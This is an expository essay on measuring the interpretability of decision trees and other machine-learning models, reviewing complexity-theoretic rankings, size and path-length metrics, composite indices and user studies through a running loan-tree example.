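If quick explanations are what makes trees special, one could use the cost of explaining a model as a definition of interpretability. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* does this for whole classes of models. It considers models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer, and four questions that one might ask about a decision:

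- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision? For an applicant in the loan tree with no past default, a low income and no guarantor, it is one.
- How small can a sufficient reason be? For the same applicant, it needs two features.
- Is a given set of features a sufficient reason?
- If some features are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a "yes"? With "no past default" fixed, three of the four combinations of income and guarantor lead to a loan.

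The paper sorts these questions by complexity class. A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources as the input grows. Five of them matter here:

- P contains problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input, which researchers usually treat as fast.
- NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer.
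- coNP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would be in NP if the computer could get instant answers to other NP problems.
- #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has.

A problem is hard for a complexity class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A class of models C₁ is defined as strictly more interpretable than C₂ with respect to a question if the question belongs to complexity class K₁ for models in C₁ and is K₂-hard for models in C₂, where K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂. Like most results of this kind, the comparisons rest on the unproved belief that these complexity classes differ.

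The paper compares three classes of models. Free binary decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin and that never test a feature twice on the same path. Perceptrons are neural networks without hidden layers that add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks with hidden layers.

| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
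| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting the cases that get a "yes" | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams do better than multilayer networks on all four questions, but the comparison with perceptrons has no clear winner. Counting is easy in a tree because one can count the cases at each leaf and add up the totals. A perceptron doesn't divide the cases into separate groups like this.

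Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision diagrams, and the proof shows that this holds even for plain decision trees. The removal method doesn't contradict this result, because it finds a reason from which no feature can be removed, and that reason may not be the smallest. In the orchid example, it can stop at three features when two would be enough. With a perceptron, one can rank the features by how much they contribute to the decision and take them from the top until they settle it. This works because a feature's contribution is the same whatever the other values are. In a tree, a feature may matter only in combination with others, so no simple ranking exists. A decision tree therefore doesn't always provide the shortest explanation of its decisions, since the path may not be the shortest reason and even a computer may be unable to find the one that is.

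As a definition of interpretability, the approach is seriously limited for very deep trees because it ranks classes of models, not individual models. The loan tree and a tree with a million leaves belong to the same class, so it ranks them equally. It therefore can't account for a tree becoming less interpretable as it grows.

The comparison also favours large trees because it measures speed relative to the size of the model. For the parity of 20 bits, a computer that visits every node of the tree once takes about two million steps, which counts as fast because the tree is so large. The network for the same function has only 20 hidden units, so trying all 1,048,576 possible inputs counts as very slow, even though a computer could easily do it. The tree makes questions easy partly because it already contains an answer for every case.

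The paper acknowledges that its analysis covers only the worst case and only explanations of single decisions. Its one result that depends on depth is for neural networks: finding the fewest changes to an input that reverse a decision is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result limits the precision of the weights and relies on a further assumption about complexity. The paper has no similar result for shallow and deep trees.

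### When the size of the tree counts

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed analysis using parameterised complexity, which measures the time needed to solve a problem by the input size, n, and a second number, k. In the best case, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means the time is at most f(k) × nᶜ, where c is a constant and f is any computable function. A large input then adds little difficulty as long as k is small. In a less favourable case, the time is n^f(k), so the power itself grows with k. Such problems form the class XP.

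For a single tree, Ordyniak and colleagues confirm that a computer can find an irreducible reason in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, but the problem is in XP when parameterized by k, the number of features in the reason, because a computer can try every set of up to k features. With 50 features, there are 19,600 sets of three, which is manageable, but more than 10 billion sets of ten. Ordyniak and colleagues also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard, which makes a much better method unlikely. A computer can therefore find the smallest reason when it has very few features, but may otherwise find only an irreducible one.

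The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if k is instead the number of leaves with the rarer answer. In the tree for 20 warning signs, only one leaf leads to a loan, so k is 1 and finding the smallest reason for any refusal is easy. A reason for refusal only has to rule out the leaves that lead to a loan, so an irreducible reason never has more features than there are such leaves.

This helps with some deep trees but not with full ones. In a full tree, the last test on each path is useful only if its two leaves give different answers. So if all the last tests in a full tree of depth 20 are useful, and the answers are "grant" and "refuse", each answer has 524,288 leaves. The result is of no practical help when k is that large. Unlike the ranking of whole classes, this analysis distinguishes a one-sided tree from a full tree of the same depth.

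Many of the trees in use today are parts of ensembles, which are groups of models that decide together. In a random forest, for example, many trees decide by majority vote. A case follows a separate path in every tree, so no single path explains the result. One way to recover an explanation is to merge the ensemble into one tree. A developer attaches a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on, and labels each final leaf with the majority answer. Ordyniak and colleagues use this construction to prove that an irreducible reason can be found in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. But merging three trees with 100 leaves each can produce a tree with a million leaves, and merging ten can produce one with 10²⁰.

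*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) compares how hard it is to explain ensembles and their individual members. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is in P for one tree but coNP-complete for an ensemble of trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for one tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ensemble. The difficulty remains even if the size of every tree is bounded by a constant, because it comes from combining the trees' votes. For linear models, checking a sufficient reason is already intractable in an ensemble of two.

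Bassan and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of a few deep trees is computationally better than one of many shallow trees. This is sound advice for a bank that wants to generate exact explanations by computer, but it can be bad advice if the bank's staff want to read the model. A person could read all 4,000 leaves of a thousand four-leaf trees in under six hours, though working out how the votes combine would be much harder. A single tree with a million leaves would take about two months to read, even though it is the more interpretable model by the computational measure.

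## Measures of interpretability and what they count

Ranking classes of models by how hard they are for a computer to explain cannot distinguish a small tree from a large one, because both belong to the same class. Researchers who compare individual trees usually count their parts. These counts are easy to make, but a tree can do well on one and badly on another. Some counts can also improve without the tree becoming easier to read.

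### Counting tests and leaves

Let L be the number of leaves in a tree, d(ℓ) the number of tests on the path to leaf ℓ, and w(ℓ) the share of cases that end at that leaf. The table gives the usual measures for the loan tree, the full tree for the parity of ten bits, and the one-sided tree for 20 warning signs.

| Measure | Formula | Loan tree | Parity tree | Warning-sign tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
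| Depth | Largest d(ℓ) | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Leaves | L | 4 | 1,024 | 21 |
| Nodes | 2L − 1 | 7 | 2,047 | 41 |
| Features used | Number of different features tested | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Mean leaf depth | Sum of d(ℓ), divided by L | 2.25 | 10 | 10.95 |
| Expected path length | Sum of w(ℓ) × d(ℓ) | 2.2 | 10 | 19.05 |

The mean leaf depth of the loan tree is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25. Of the 100 applicants, ten face one test, 60 face two and 30 face three, so the expected path length is (10 × 1 + 60 × 2 + 30 × 3)/100 = 2.2. The last figure for the warning-sign tree assumes that nine in ten applicants show no sign and that the rest stop in equal numbers at each of the 20 tests.

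The numbers of leaves and nodes track global understanding, because anyone who wants to know the whole policy has to read every leaf. Expected path length tracks local understanding, because it is the average number of tests an applicant has to read, and depth is the maximum. The number of features used matters for both, since a reader has to know what each feature means, but it is a poor guide to the tree's size. A one-sided tree with 11 leaves can use the same ten features as the parity tree.

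The parity tree has nearly 50 times as many leaves as the warning-sign tree, but its expected path is about half as long. A regulator would much rather read the warning-sign tree, while an applicant checking one decision has less to read in the parity tree. Mean leaf depth is almost the same for both trees because it weights every leaf equally, however few people reach it.

Expected path length also changes with the population. If half of the bank's applicants had a past default and the others were divided as before, the figure for the loan tree would fall from 2.2 to about 1.67, even though nobody would understand the tree any better.

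In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) used expected path length, which they call average path length, to measure Lipton's simulatability. It is the average number of yes-or-no checks a person makes to work out a prediction. They did not count nodes because that could penalise an accurate tree with short paths for most cases and complicated logic for a few outliers. This is a good reason if people only want to follow individual predictions, but a regulator would have to read the complicated logic too.

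Wu and colleagues used the measure to train neural networks. Their method grows a decision tree that imitates the network, finds the tree's average path length, and penalises the network for long paths. Training requires an estimate of how a small change in the weights would affect the penalty, and growing a tree cannot provide one, so they train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the weights. The method favours networks whose answers a small tree can reproduce closely. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, a 2019 paper that uses the same measure, fixes how accurately the tree must imitate the network. Without this requirement, a network could get a good score from a short tree that imitates it badly.

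### Counting features instead of tests

A path with five tests on income can be easier to explain than a path with three tests on different features, because the five tests combine into a single range of incomes. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the explanation size of a leaf, e(ℓ), as the number of different features tested on its path. A tree's average explanation size is the sum of w(ℓ) × e(ℓ) over all leaves, and its worst case is the largest e(ℓ). The loan tree never tests a feature twice on one path, so its average (2.2) and worst case (3) are the same as for path length.

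In one of their examples, which uses a dataset for diagnosing faults in electric drives, CART and their own algorithm produced trees of the same size and similar accuracy. For a leaf that covers about 11,500 training cases, CART's tree sets conditions on three measurements. The corresponding leaf in the other tree requires only that measurement D11 lie between −0.01 and 0.03.

An earlier paper, *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020), uses "explanation size" differently, for lists of rules. There, the size is the number of conditions in the rule that decides a case and in every rule before it, plus one for the answer. The earlier rules count because the reader has to see why none of them applied. If the bank wrote its loan tree as such a list, an applicant who got a loan because of a guarantor would have an explanation of size 4.

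Minimising explanation size in Souza's sense can produce a very different tree from minimising depth. Suppose that 1,024 past applicants all had different incomes, that the bank lent only to those with both a guarantor and a steady job, and that approved and refused applicants happen to alternate when listed by income. A tree that tests for a guarantor and a job classifies everybody correctly, with a depth and worst-case explanation size of 2. A tree that tests only income has to separate each applicant from the next, so it needs 1,024 leaves and a depth of at least 10. Its explanation size is still 1, because every explanation has the form "income between 23,410 and 23,440". By this measure the second tree is better, although it is far larger and would be useless for new applicants.

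Souza and colleagues prove that the extra depth need not be enormous. For any n cases, some tree has both the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most

2d* + log₂ n,

where d* is the smallest depth at which any tree can classify all the cases correctly. For the 1,024 applicants this allows a depth of 14. The proof starts with a tree whose tests have a separate branch for every value of a feature, so that no path needs to test a feature twice. It then replaces each of these tests with a small group of yes-or-no tests on the same feature, and puts the branches that lead to many cases near the top. A second theorem shows that one cannot always have the best of both: on some datasets, any tree that is shallower by a constant factor needs a much larger explanation size. Cicalese and Laber (2025), in *Decision trees with short explainable rules*, return to the theory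 and give fast algorithms that come within a factor proportional to ln n of the best possible values for both.

CART picks the test with the lowest Gini score. The practical algorithm in the 2022 paper multiplies a test's score by 0.97 if its feature already appears on the path, which favors reusing features when scores are close. It also limits which tests are eligible, and the theoretical guarantee depends on this limit. On 20 datasets, with a maximum depth of 6, the average explanation size was 2.93 features, compared with 3.97 for CART, and the average accuracy was almost identical. On data about credit-card defaults, the explanation size fell from 4.29 to 1.45 without a loss of accuracy. On poker hands, it fell from 4.30 to 1.80, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.9%.

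Explanation size still includes features that make no difference to the decision. In the loan tree, the explanation size is 3 for the 12 applicants who got a loan because of a guarantor, but an irreducible reason needs only 2 features. Counting only the features in the irreducible reason on each path gives an average of 1.9 for the 100 applicants.

*Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) shortens explanations by running several small trees in sequence, stopping at the first positive answer, and showing the user only the path in that tree. Explanations of positive answers became more than 40% shorter than in an ordinary tree. Leaving out the earlier trees is fair, because they could only have led to the same positive answer sooner, but it doesn't help a user understand the whole model.

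### Comparing trees with other models

Leaves and paths are no help in comparing a tree with a linear model or a neural network. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, point out that researchers usually measure the simplicity of a tree by its leaves and that of a regression model by its nonzero weights, and that these numbers are comparable only within one kind of model. They propose "decision complexity", defined as the minimum number of parameters that a trained model needs to make a prediction on a new case. In practice they count:

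- all the nodes of a decision tree, or of every tree in a random forest;
- the features in a linear model, plus one if it has a constant term;
- all the training cases for a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar old ones;
- all the connections in a neural network.

The loan tree has a decision complexity of 7. For the parity of ten bits, the decision tree has 2,047 nodes, while the network has 110 connections, with 10 × 10 from the inputs to the hidden units and 10 from the hidden units to the output. By this measure the tree is almost 19 times as complex as the network.

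However, the count for trees does not match the definition. A parity tree uses only 11 of its 2,047 nodes, ten tests and one leaf, to make a prediction, while the network uses all 110 connections every time. Counting only the parts used in a single prediction would make the network ten times as complex as the tree. Jo and colleagues justify counting every node on the grounds that the number corresponds to how often a case is routed through the tree, but a case follows only one path. Decision complexity therefore measures the size of the whole tree, which is reasonable for global understanding but not for the local kind that the definition describes.

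A reader can also nearly always understand a single test at a decision tree's node, but seldom the weight of a single connection in a network. The parity network is an exception, because its 100 connections from the inputs all have the same weight and the remaining ten alternate between +1 and −1. A network of the same shape with 110 arbitrary weights would have the same decision complexity, but probably nobody could say what it does.

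No one has established how many nodes are as hard to follow as one connection. This matters for ten bits, because the network would be harder to follow than the tree if one connection were as hard to follow as 19 nodes. For 20 bits, the tree has 2,097,151 nodes and the network has 420 connections, so one connection would have to be as hard to follow as about 5,000 nodes for the same to be true. With a difference that large, these crude units are good enough to compare the two.

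These measures are less reliable for small models. The weighted sum that matches the loan tree on all eight combinations has three features and a constant, so its decision complexity is 4, compared with 7 for the tree. But the weights, unlike the tree, are misleading about guarantors for applicants with a past default. This example supports Jo and colleagues' caution in claiming only that their measure captures part of simulatability.

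### Measuring the function

Another way to compare different kinds of model is to ignore their parts and study how their outputs depend on their inputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, split a model's function f into a constant, a part for each feature taken alone, and a remainder:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + remainder.

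The single-feature parts are the main effects, and the remainder contains the interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Three measures follow from this. The first is the number of features the function uses. The second, interaction strength, is the share of the function's variation that the main effects cannot reproduce. The third, main effect complexity, is how complicated a curve is needed to draw each main effect.

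Suppose a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the eight combinations of features are equally important. The loan tree grants a loan for three of the eight, so the best constant prediction is 3/8, with a mean squared error of 15/64. The best weighted sum of the features reduces the error to 4/64. The interaction strength is the ratio of the second error to the first, 4/15, or about 0.27. The tree uses three features, and its main effects are as simple as possible because a yes-or-no feature has only two values.

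For the parity of ten bits, the interaction strength is 1, the highest possible value. Knowing a single bit does not help predict the answer, so the main effects reproduce none of the variation. The value is the same for a tree with 1,024 leaves, a network with ten hidden units and a sentence in English, because all three represent the same function. Such a measure fits Räz's idea that people try to understand functions, but it leaves out his further point that they do so through some representation. Strong interaction also does not always make a function hard to understand, since parity has a very simple rule.

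Molnar and colleagues had a narrower purpose. Their measures are meant to reveal the model complexity, especially interactions between features, that can make post-hoc explanations misleading or long-winded. They do this well here. An interaction strength of 0.27 is good reason for caution about the weighted sum for the loan tree, and a value of 1 correctly implies that a weighted sum for parity would be worthless.

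### An index that includes accuracy

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, combine three scores into a single index:

index = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity.

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1, and the analyst chooses them. Each score has its own formula:

- Predictivity is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a simple baseline. For a yes-or-no answer, the baseline always gives the more common one.
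- Stability compares the rules R and R′ that the same algorithm learns from two separate samples. It is 2|R ∩ R′| / (|R| + |R′|), where the vertical bars mean "number of rules in". Thresholds that fall within the same band count as equal.
- Simplicity is the smallest total rule length among the models being compared, divided by the model's own total. The length of a rule is its number of conditions.

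The loan tree has four rules, with 1, 2, 3 and 3 conditions, so its total rule length is 9. If it makes no errors on new applicants, its predictivity is 1. A full tree of depth 20 has a total rule length of 20 × 1,048,576, or about 21 million. It would still get the top score for simplicity if every other model in the comparison had a larger total.

Stability has a similar weakness, because it compares rules rather than decisions. Suppose a second sample produces a tree that tests income first. For richer applicants, it then checks for past defaults. For poorer ones, it checks for a guarantor and, if they have one, for past defaults. This tree has five rules, only two of which match the loan tree's four, so the stability score is 2 × 2/(4 + 5), or 0.44, even though both trees give every applicant the same answer.

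Adding another model to a comparison can even reverse the order of the first two. Suppose the first two are the loan tree and a tree that tests only for a past default, refusing applicants who have one and lending to everyone else. The second tree gets 18 applicants wrong and the baseline of lending to everyone gets 28 wrong, so the tree's predictivity is 1 − 18/28, or 0.36. The added model is an algorithm with the same policy written as a single rule, "if past default, refuse", and it grants a loan whenever the rule does not apply. With equal weights and perfect stability for all three, the results are as follows.

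| Model | Total rule length | Index before adding the single rule | Index afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan tree | 9 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Tree with one test | 2 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Single rule | 1 | – | 0.79 |

The single rule halves the simplicity scores of both trees, which lowers the smaller tree's score by more. Margot and Luta warn that the index makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared. They add that scoring one model's simplicity by itself would require a threshold, perhaps from a survey of how large a rule set people would accept.

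Including accuracy in the index is also questionable. High predictivity does give people confidence in a model, as Margot and Luta argue, but a correct model can be impossible to understand, as Michie's chess tree was. An analyst can consider accuracy and readability together without adding them up. A single total does not show whether a model scored well because people can read it or because it makes few mistakes.

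### Good scores for unreadable models

Developers can improve most of these scores by packing several conditions into one test. The whole loan policy fits into the test "no past default, and either an income of at least 20,000 or a guarantor?" The bank grants the loan if the answer is yes and refuses it otherwise. The new tree has a depth of 1, two leaves, three nodes and an expected path length of 1. Packing does little harm for a rule this short. But if tests can be arbitrarily complicated, the same trick can reduce any yes-or-no model to a tree of this size, including a tree with a million leaves or a neural network.

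Something similar can happen unintentionally. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, study sets of unordered rules. Earlier methods minimised the number of rules first and their length second, so they often produced a few very long rules. Yu and colleagues instead minimise the total number of conditions. Counting conditions also corrects for packed tests. The single test for the loan policy contains three, and counting them removes most of the apparent gain.

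Counting conditions does not detect obscure features. "F1 above 0.62" is a single condition, although F1 is a weighted mixture of forty account records. The loan tree therefore gets the same scores for depth, leaves, path length and explanation size whether it tests F1, F2 and F3 or plain facts about the applicant. Measures based on the function have the same problem. If a developer computes a credit score with a large neural network and gives a tree that score as its only feature, the tree uses one feature and has no interactions.

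Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, let users say which features they prefer. They build small trees that imitate an opaque model, and look for trees that offer a good balance between accuracy and explainability. The explainability score of a tree is

(B − m)(W + 1) + the sum of the weights of its tests,

where B is the largest number of tests allowed, m is the number in the tree, and W is the highest weight that a user has given to any feature. With B = 5 and a weight of 3 for each feature, the loan tree scores 2 × 4 + 9 = 17.

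The weights are a sensible way to handle obscure features, but a tree can still score higher by packing many conditions into one test. A single test that contained the whole loan policy would score 4 × 4 + 3 = 19. Even if users disliked that test and gave it a weight of 1, it would score 17, the same as the loan tree. The score also doesn't depend on how many branches a test has. In one of the paper's examples, about a system that steers aircraft on the ground, a test on the type of cloud has six branches but counts as one test. Five tests with six branches each could lead to 26 leaves, compared with six leaves for five yes-or-no tests.

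### Path lengths for game-playing programs

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses average path length to support a claim about programs that play video games. In the game Seaquest, a player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. An older program, NUDGE, chooses individual moves with 16 readable rules that contain 46 conditions. The new program, NEXUS, uses a few readable rules to choose a skill, such as surfacing or fighting, and a neural network carries it out. The paper gives an average path length of 23.56 checks for NUDGE, 3 for the fully rule-based version of NEXUS, and 2.50 for a mixed version.

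In these averages, Emunds and colleagues give every path the same weight, however often the program follows it, whereas Wu and colleagues average over a set of real cases. For the mixed version, Emunds and colleagues assume that the program has to check whether all the divers are on board only half the time, because low oxygen makes that check unnecessary in the other half. But their own figures on how the program plays imply that surfacing is an option in only about 10% of steps. In the remaining 90%, the program has to make both checks, so a realistic average is between 2.9 and 3.

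The comparison also assumes that NEXUS stops checking a rule as soon as the outcome is clear, while NUDGE checks every condition of each rule that fails. If NUDGE stopped at the first condition of each failed rule, its average would be about 10.4. If neither program could stop early, the averages would be 23.56 for NUDGE and 3.25 for NEXUS. NEXUS has shorter paths under all of these assumptions, but the advantage of its rule-based version over NUDGE could be as small as a factor of 3.5, compared with nearly eight in the published figures.

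A more serious limitation is that the count leaves out the neural networks that carry out the skills. The paper acknowledges this and claims only that people can see why the program chose a skill, not how the program performs it. "Fight enemies" is still a packed step, since one name covers everything a network does to aim, dodge and shoot. The mixed version even has a shorter average path than the fully rule-based one, although its rules only narrow the options and a learned network makes the final choice. The paper calls that choice only partially interpretable.

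### Seven items in memory

Emunds and colleagues add that the path lengths for NEXUS are well within the limits of human working memory, which they put at seven items, plus or minus two. They cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues. The 2019 study is more relevant because it tested people using explanations, whereas Miller reviewed experiments on quite different tasks, such as telling tones apart and repeating a short list after hearing it once.

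Miller's limit does not apply directly to path length, because someone following a path on paper has to remember only where they are and can look back at any earlier test. They can follow 20 tests as reliably as five, though it takes longer. Memory matters more when a person considers several rules together, or listens to a bank employee read out the reasons for a refusal over the telephone. The difficulty then depends on how many things the person has to keep in mind at once, which average path length does not measure.

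Miller also counted "chunks", units familiar to the person remembering them. He described someone who could repeat about 40 binary digits by grouping them and naming each group. An experienced Seaquest player might likewise remember "enemy in the line of fire" as one item, although NUDGE needs four conditions to express it. A path with ten conditions could therefore be within one person's limit and beyond another's. Later research, notably by Nelson Cowan, suggests a smaller limit of about four chunks when people cannot group or rehearse the items.

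Limited memory is therefore a reasonable argument for keeping explanations short, but it does not justify a cut-off of seven or nine tests. The figures for NEXUS would be below almost any proposed limit, and the paper leaves a user study for future work.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, observe that even exact reasons may be too long for people to take in, so they look for the smallest set of features that makes the tree's answer sufficiently probable, without guaranteeing it. For an applicant who got a loan because of a guarantor, the exact reason is "no past default and a guarantor". If a probability of 75% is enough, the reason can be shortened to "no past default", because three of the four combinations of income and guarantor then lead to a loan. But this shorter reason also applies to the 18 applicants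 who were refused because they lacked both income and a guarantor.

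## What experiments with readers of trees have found

The number of leaves or tests in a tree is a useful measure of interpretability only if people find trees with high counts harder to use. Several research groups have tested this by giving people small trees and recording how quickly and accurately they answer questions about them.

### Questions about a tree of animals

For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave a 98-question survey to 69 data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom finished it. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, fish and insect by testing familiar properties, such as whether the animal has feathers or gives milk. They had 3 to 11 leaves and a depth of 2 to 7, and some tests had three or four branches instead of two.

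Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

- Classify: use the tree to find the class of an animal from a table of its properties.
- Explain: say which properties of, for example, a fish would have to change for the tree to call it an amphibian, which would have to stay the same, and which are irrelevant.
- Validate: decide whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class, such as "amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe".
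- Discover: find a property that is unusual for a class, such as being unable to fly for a bird.

| Task | Questions | Mean time per answer | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | 30 | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Validate | 23 | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

Time and difficulty depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. In the loan tree, a question about an applicant with a past default has a question depth of 1, and one about an applicant who needs a guarantor has a depth of 3. For the classify task, the researchers made 18 comparisons in which only question depth differed. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13, and people rated it significantly harder in 16.

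The number of leaves had a weaker effect than question depth, and it hardly mattered when the answer was near the root. Its effect came closer to that of question depth in the validate and discover tasks, where people had to look through more of the tree. These results support one claim made by defenders of large trees, that a person who follows a single path can ignore the other branches, at least in trees of this size.

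Question depth had no measurable effect on how often people classified animals correctly, but only about 50 of the 2,070 answers in that task were wrong, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. In the other three tasks, accuracy tended to fall as questions got deeper, but the declines were not statistically significant.

Experience made a large difference in the harder tasks. Data-mining experts got 96% of the explain questions right, compared with 83% for students. In the discover task, experts got 89% right and students 64%. The students had all taken at least an introductory course in data mining, so most loan applicants would probably do worse.

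### Opinions about whole trees

The survey also asked people to rate 11 trees on a five-point scale. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, give the wording of the scale. At the easiest level, a person can remember the tree and explain it to somebody else without looking at it. At the hardest, they need the picture even to use the tree, and can explain it only if the other person can see it too. This is a test of global understanding, and the number of leaves did very well as a predictor. Its correlation with the average ratings was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes and 0.57 for depth. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose exactly in line with the measure.)

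People also compared pairs of trees on a scale from 0 (equally comprehensible) to 3 (one is much more comprehensible). They rated a tree with 4 leaves as more comprehensible than a tree with 10, by an average of 1.92 points. The average difference was only 0.15 between a tree of depth 2 and a tree of depth 4 that both had nine leaves and three branches at each test. Size therefore seems to matter much more than depth for understanding a whole tree, as the comparison between full and one-sided trees would suggest.

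Presentation mattered about as much as size. Drawn trees scored 2.31 points higher than the same kind of tree in plain text, a larger difference than that between trees with 4 leaves and trees with 10. Meaningful names for features and classes scored 1.54 points higher than meaningless ones. Measures of size capture neither effect. The result for names is also direct evidence that replacing plain facts with features such as F1 makes a tree harder to understand, even though its shape stays the same.

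Piltaver and colleagues propose two new measures of how hard a tree is to understand:

c₁ = the sum of w(ℓ) × d(ℓ) over all leaves,

c₂ = the sum of w(ℓ) × b(ℓ) over all leaves.

Here d(ℓ) is the number of tests on the path to leaf ℓ, and b(ℓ) is the total number of branches at those tests. The analyst chooses the weight w(ℓ). If every weight is 1, the loan tree has c₁ = 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is also its total rule length, and c₂ = 18. If each weight is the share of applicants who reach that leaf, c₁ is the expected path length, 2.2. In a tree with only yes-or-no tests, c₂ is twice c₁, so the two measures can rank trees differently only if some tests have more than two branches.

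With equal weights, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂. Weighting c₂ by the share of cases at each leaf raised the correlation to 0.94, still no better than counting leaves. But with the new measures, an analyst can give more weight to common cases or important classes. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top of a tree, where people reach them after few tests.

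The high correlation for the weighted version of c₂ may not hold for larger trees. The weighted c₂ is 20 for the ten-bit parity tree and about 38 for the tree with 20 warning signs. By this measure, the parity tree would be much easier to understand, although it has nearly 50 times as many leaves. Among trees with at most ten leaves, longer paths usually come with more leaves, so the ratings cannot show which of the two would matter more in trees where they don't.

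### Tables, trees and rules

A tree is one way to write down a set of decisions. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with decision tables, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a formula. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and gives the answer for each. For the loan policy, the table could have one column for each of the four kinds of applicant that the tree distinguishes.

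According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats. In a vote afterwards, they clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

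An older laboratory experiment, *Structured tools and conditional logic*, had a different result. It compared decision trees, decision tables and structured English, which is ordinary language arranged like a computer program. When people had to identify the conditions that lead to each action, they did best with trees and worst with tables. The best format therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on the people, so trees have no general advantage over other readable formats.

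Switching to a table would not solve the problem of size. A table with a column for every combination of 20 yes-or-no features would have 1,048,576 columns, as many as a full tree of depth 20 has leaves. Merging columns that lead to the same answer helps only if the policy has a pattern to exploit, as the warning-sign rule does.

### Working out a model's answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested Lipton's simulatability directly. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the results of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The models used two to five features with names such as a and b, and the data were artificial, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. For the regression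 and the network, people followed a worksheet that set out the arithmetic step by step.

People first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one set of numbers, then had to say what the answer would be after a small change to one of them. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Original numbers | Changed numbers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
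| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People clearly did best with trees, even though the neural network had only three units in its hidden layer. On the second question, they did no better with the network than by guessing. But the experiment does not test Lipton's claim about very large trees and compact networks, and Slack and colleagues accept that this claim may be true.

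They also tested a measure that applies to all three models, the number of operations a computer performs to produce the answer. At each test in a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch. A path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations, so five tests take 17 and ten take 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and for trees they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models.

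A path of 20 tests takes 62 operations. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, because participants consistently failed with the largest networks. A path would need 33 tests to exceed 100 operations. These results are weak evidence that people can manage a path of 20 tests. An operation in a network may be a multiplication of two decimals, which is harder than checking whether one number is below another. The researchers also did not test other models with as many operations as the largest networks. The measure depends only on the path, so a full tree and a one-sided tree of depth 20 can have the same number of operations for a given case.

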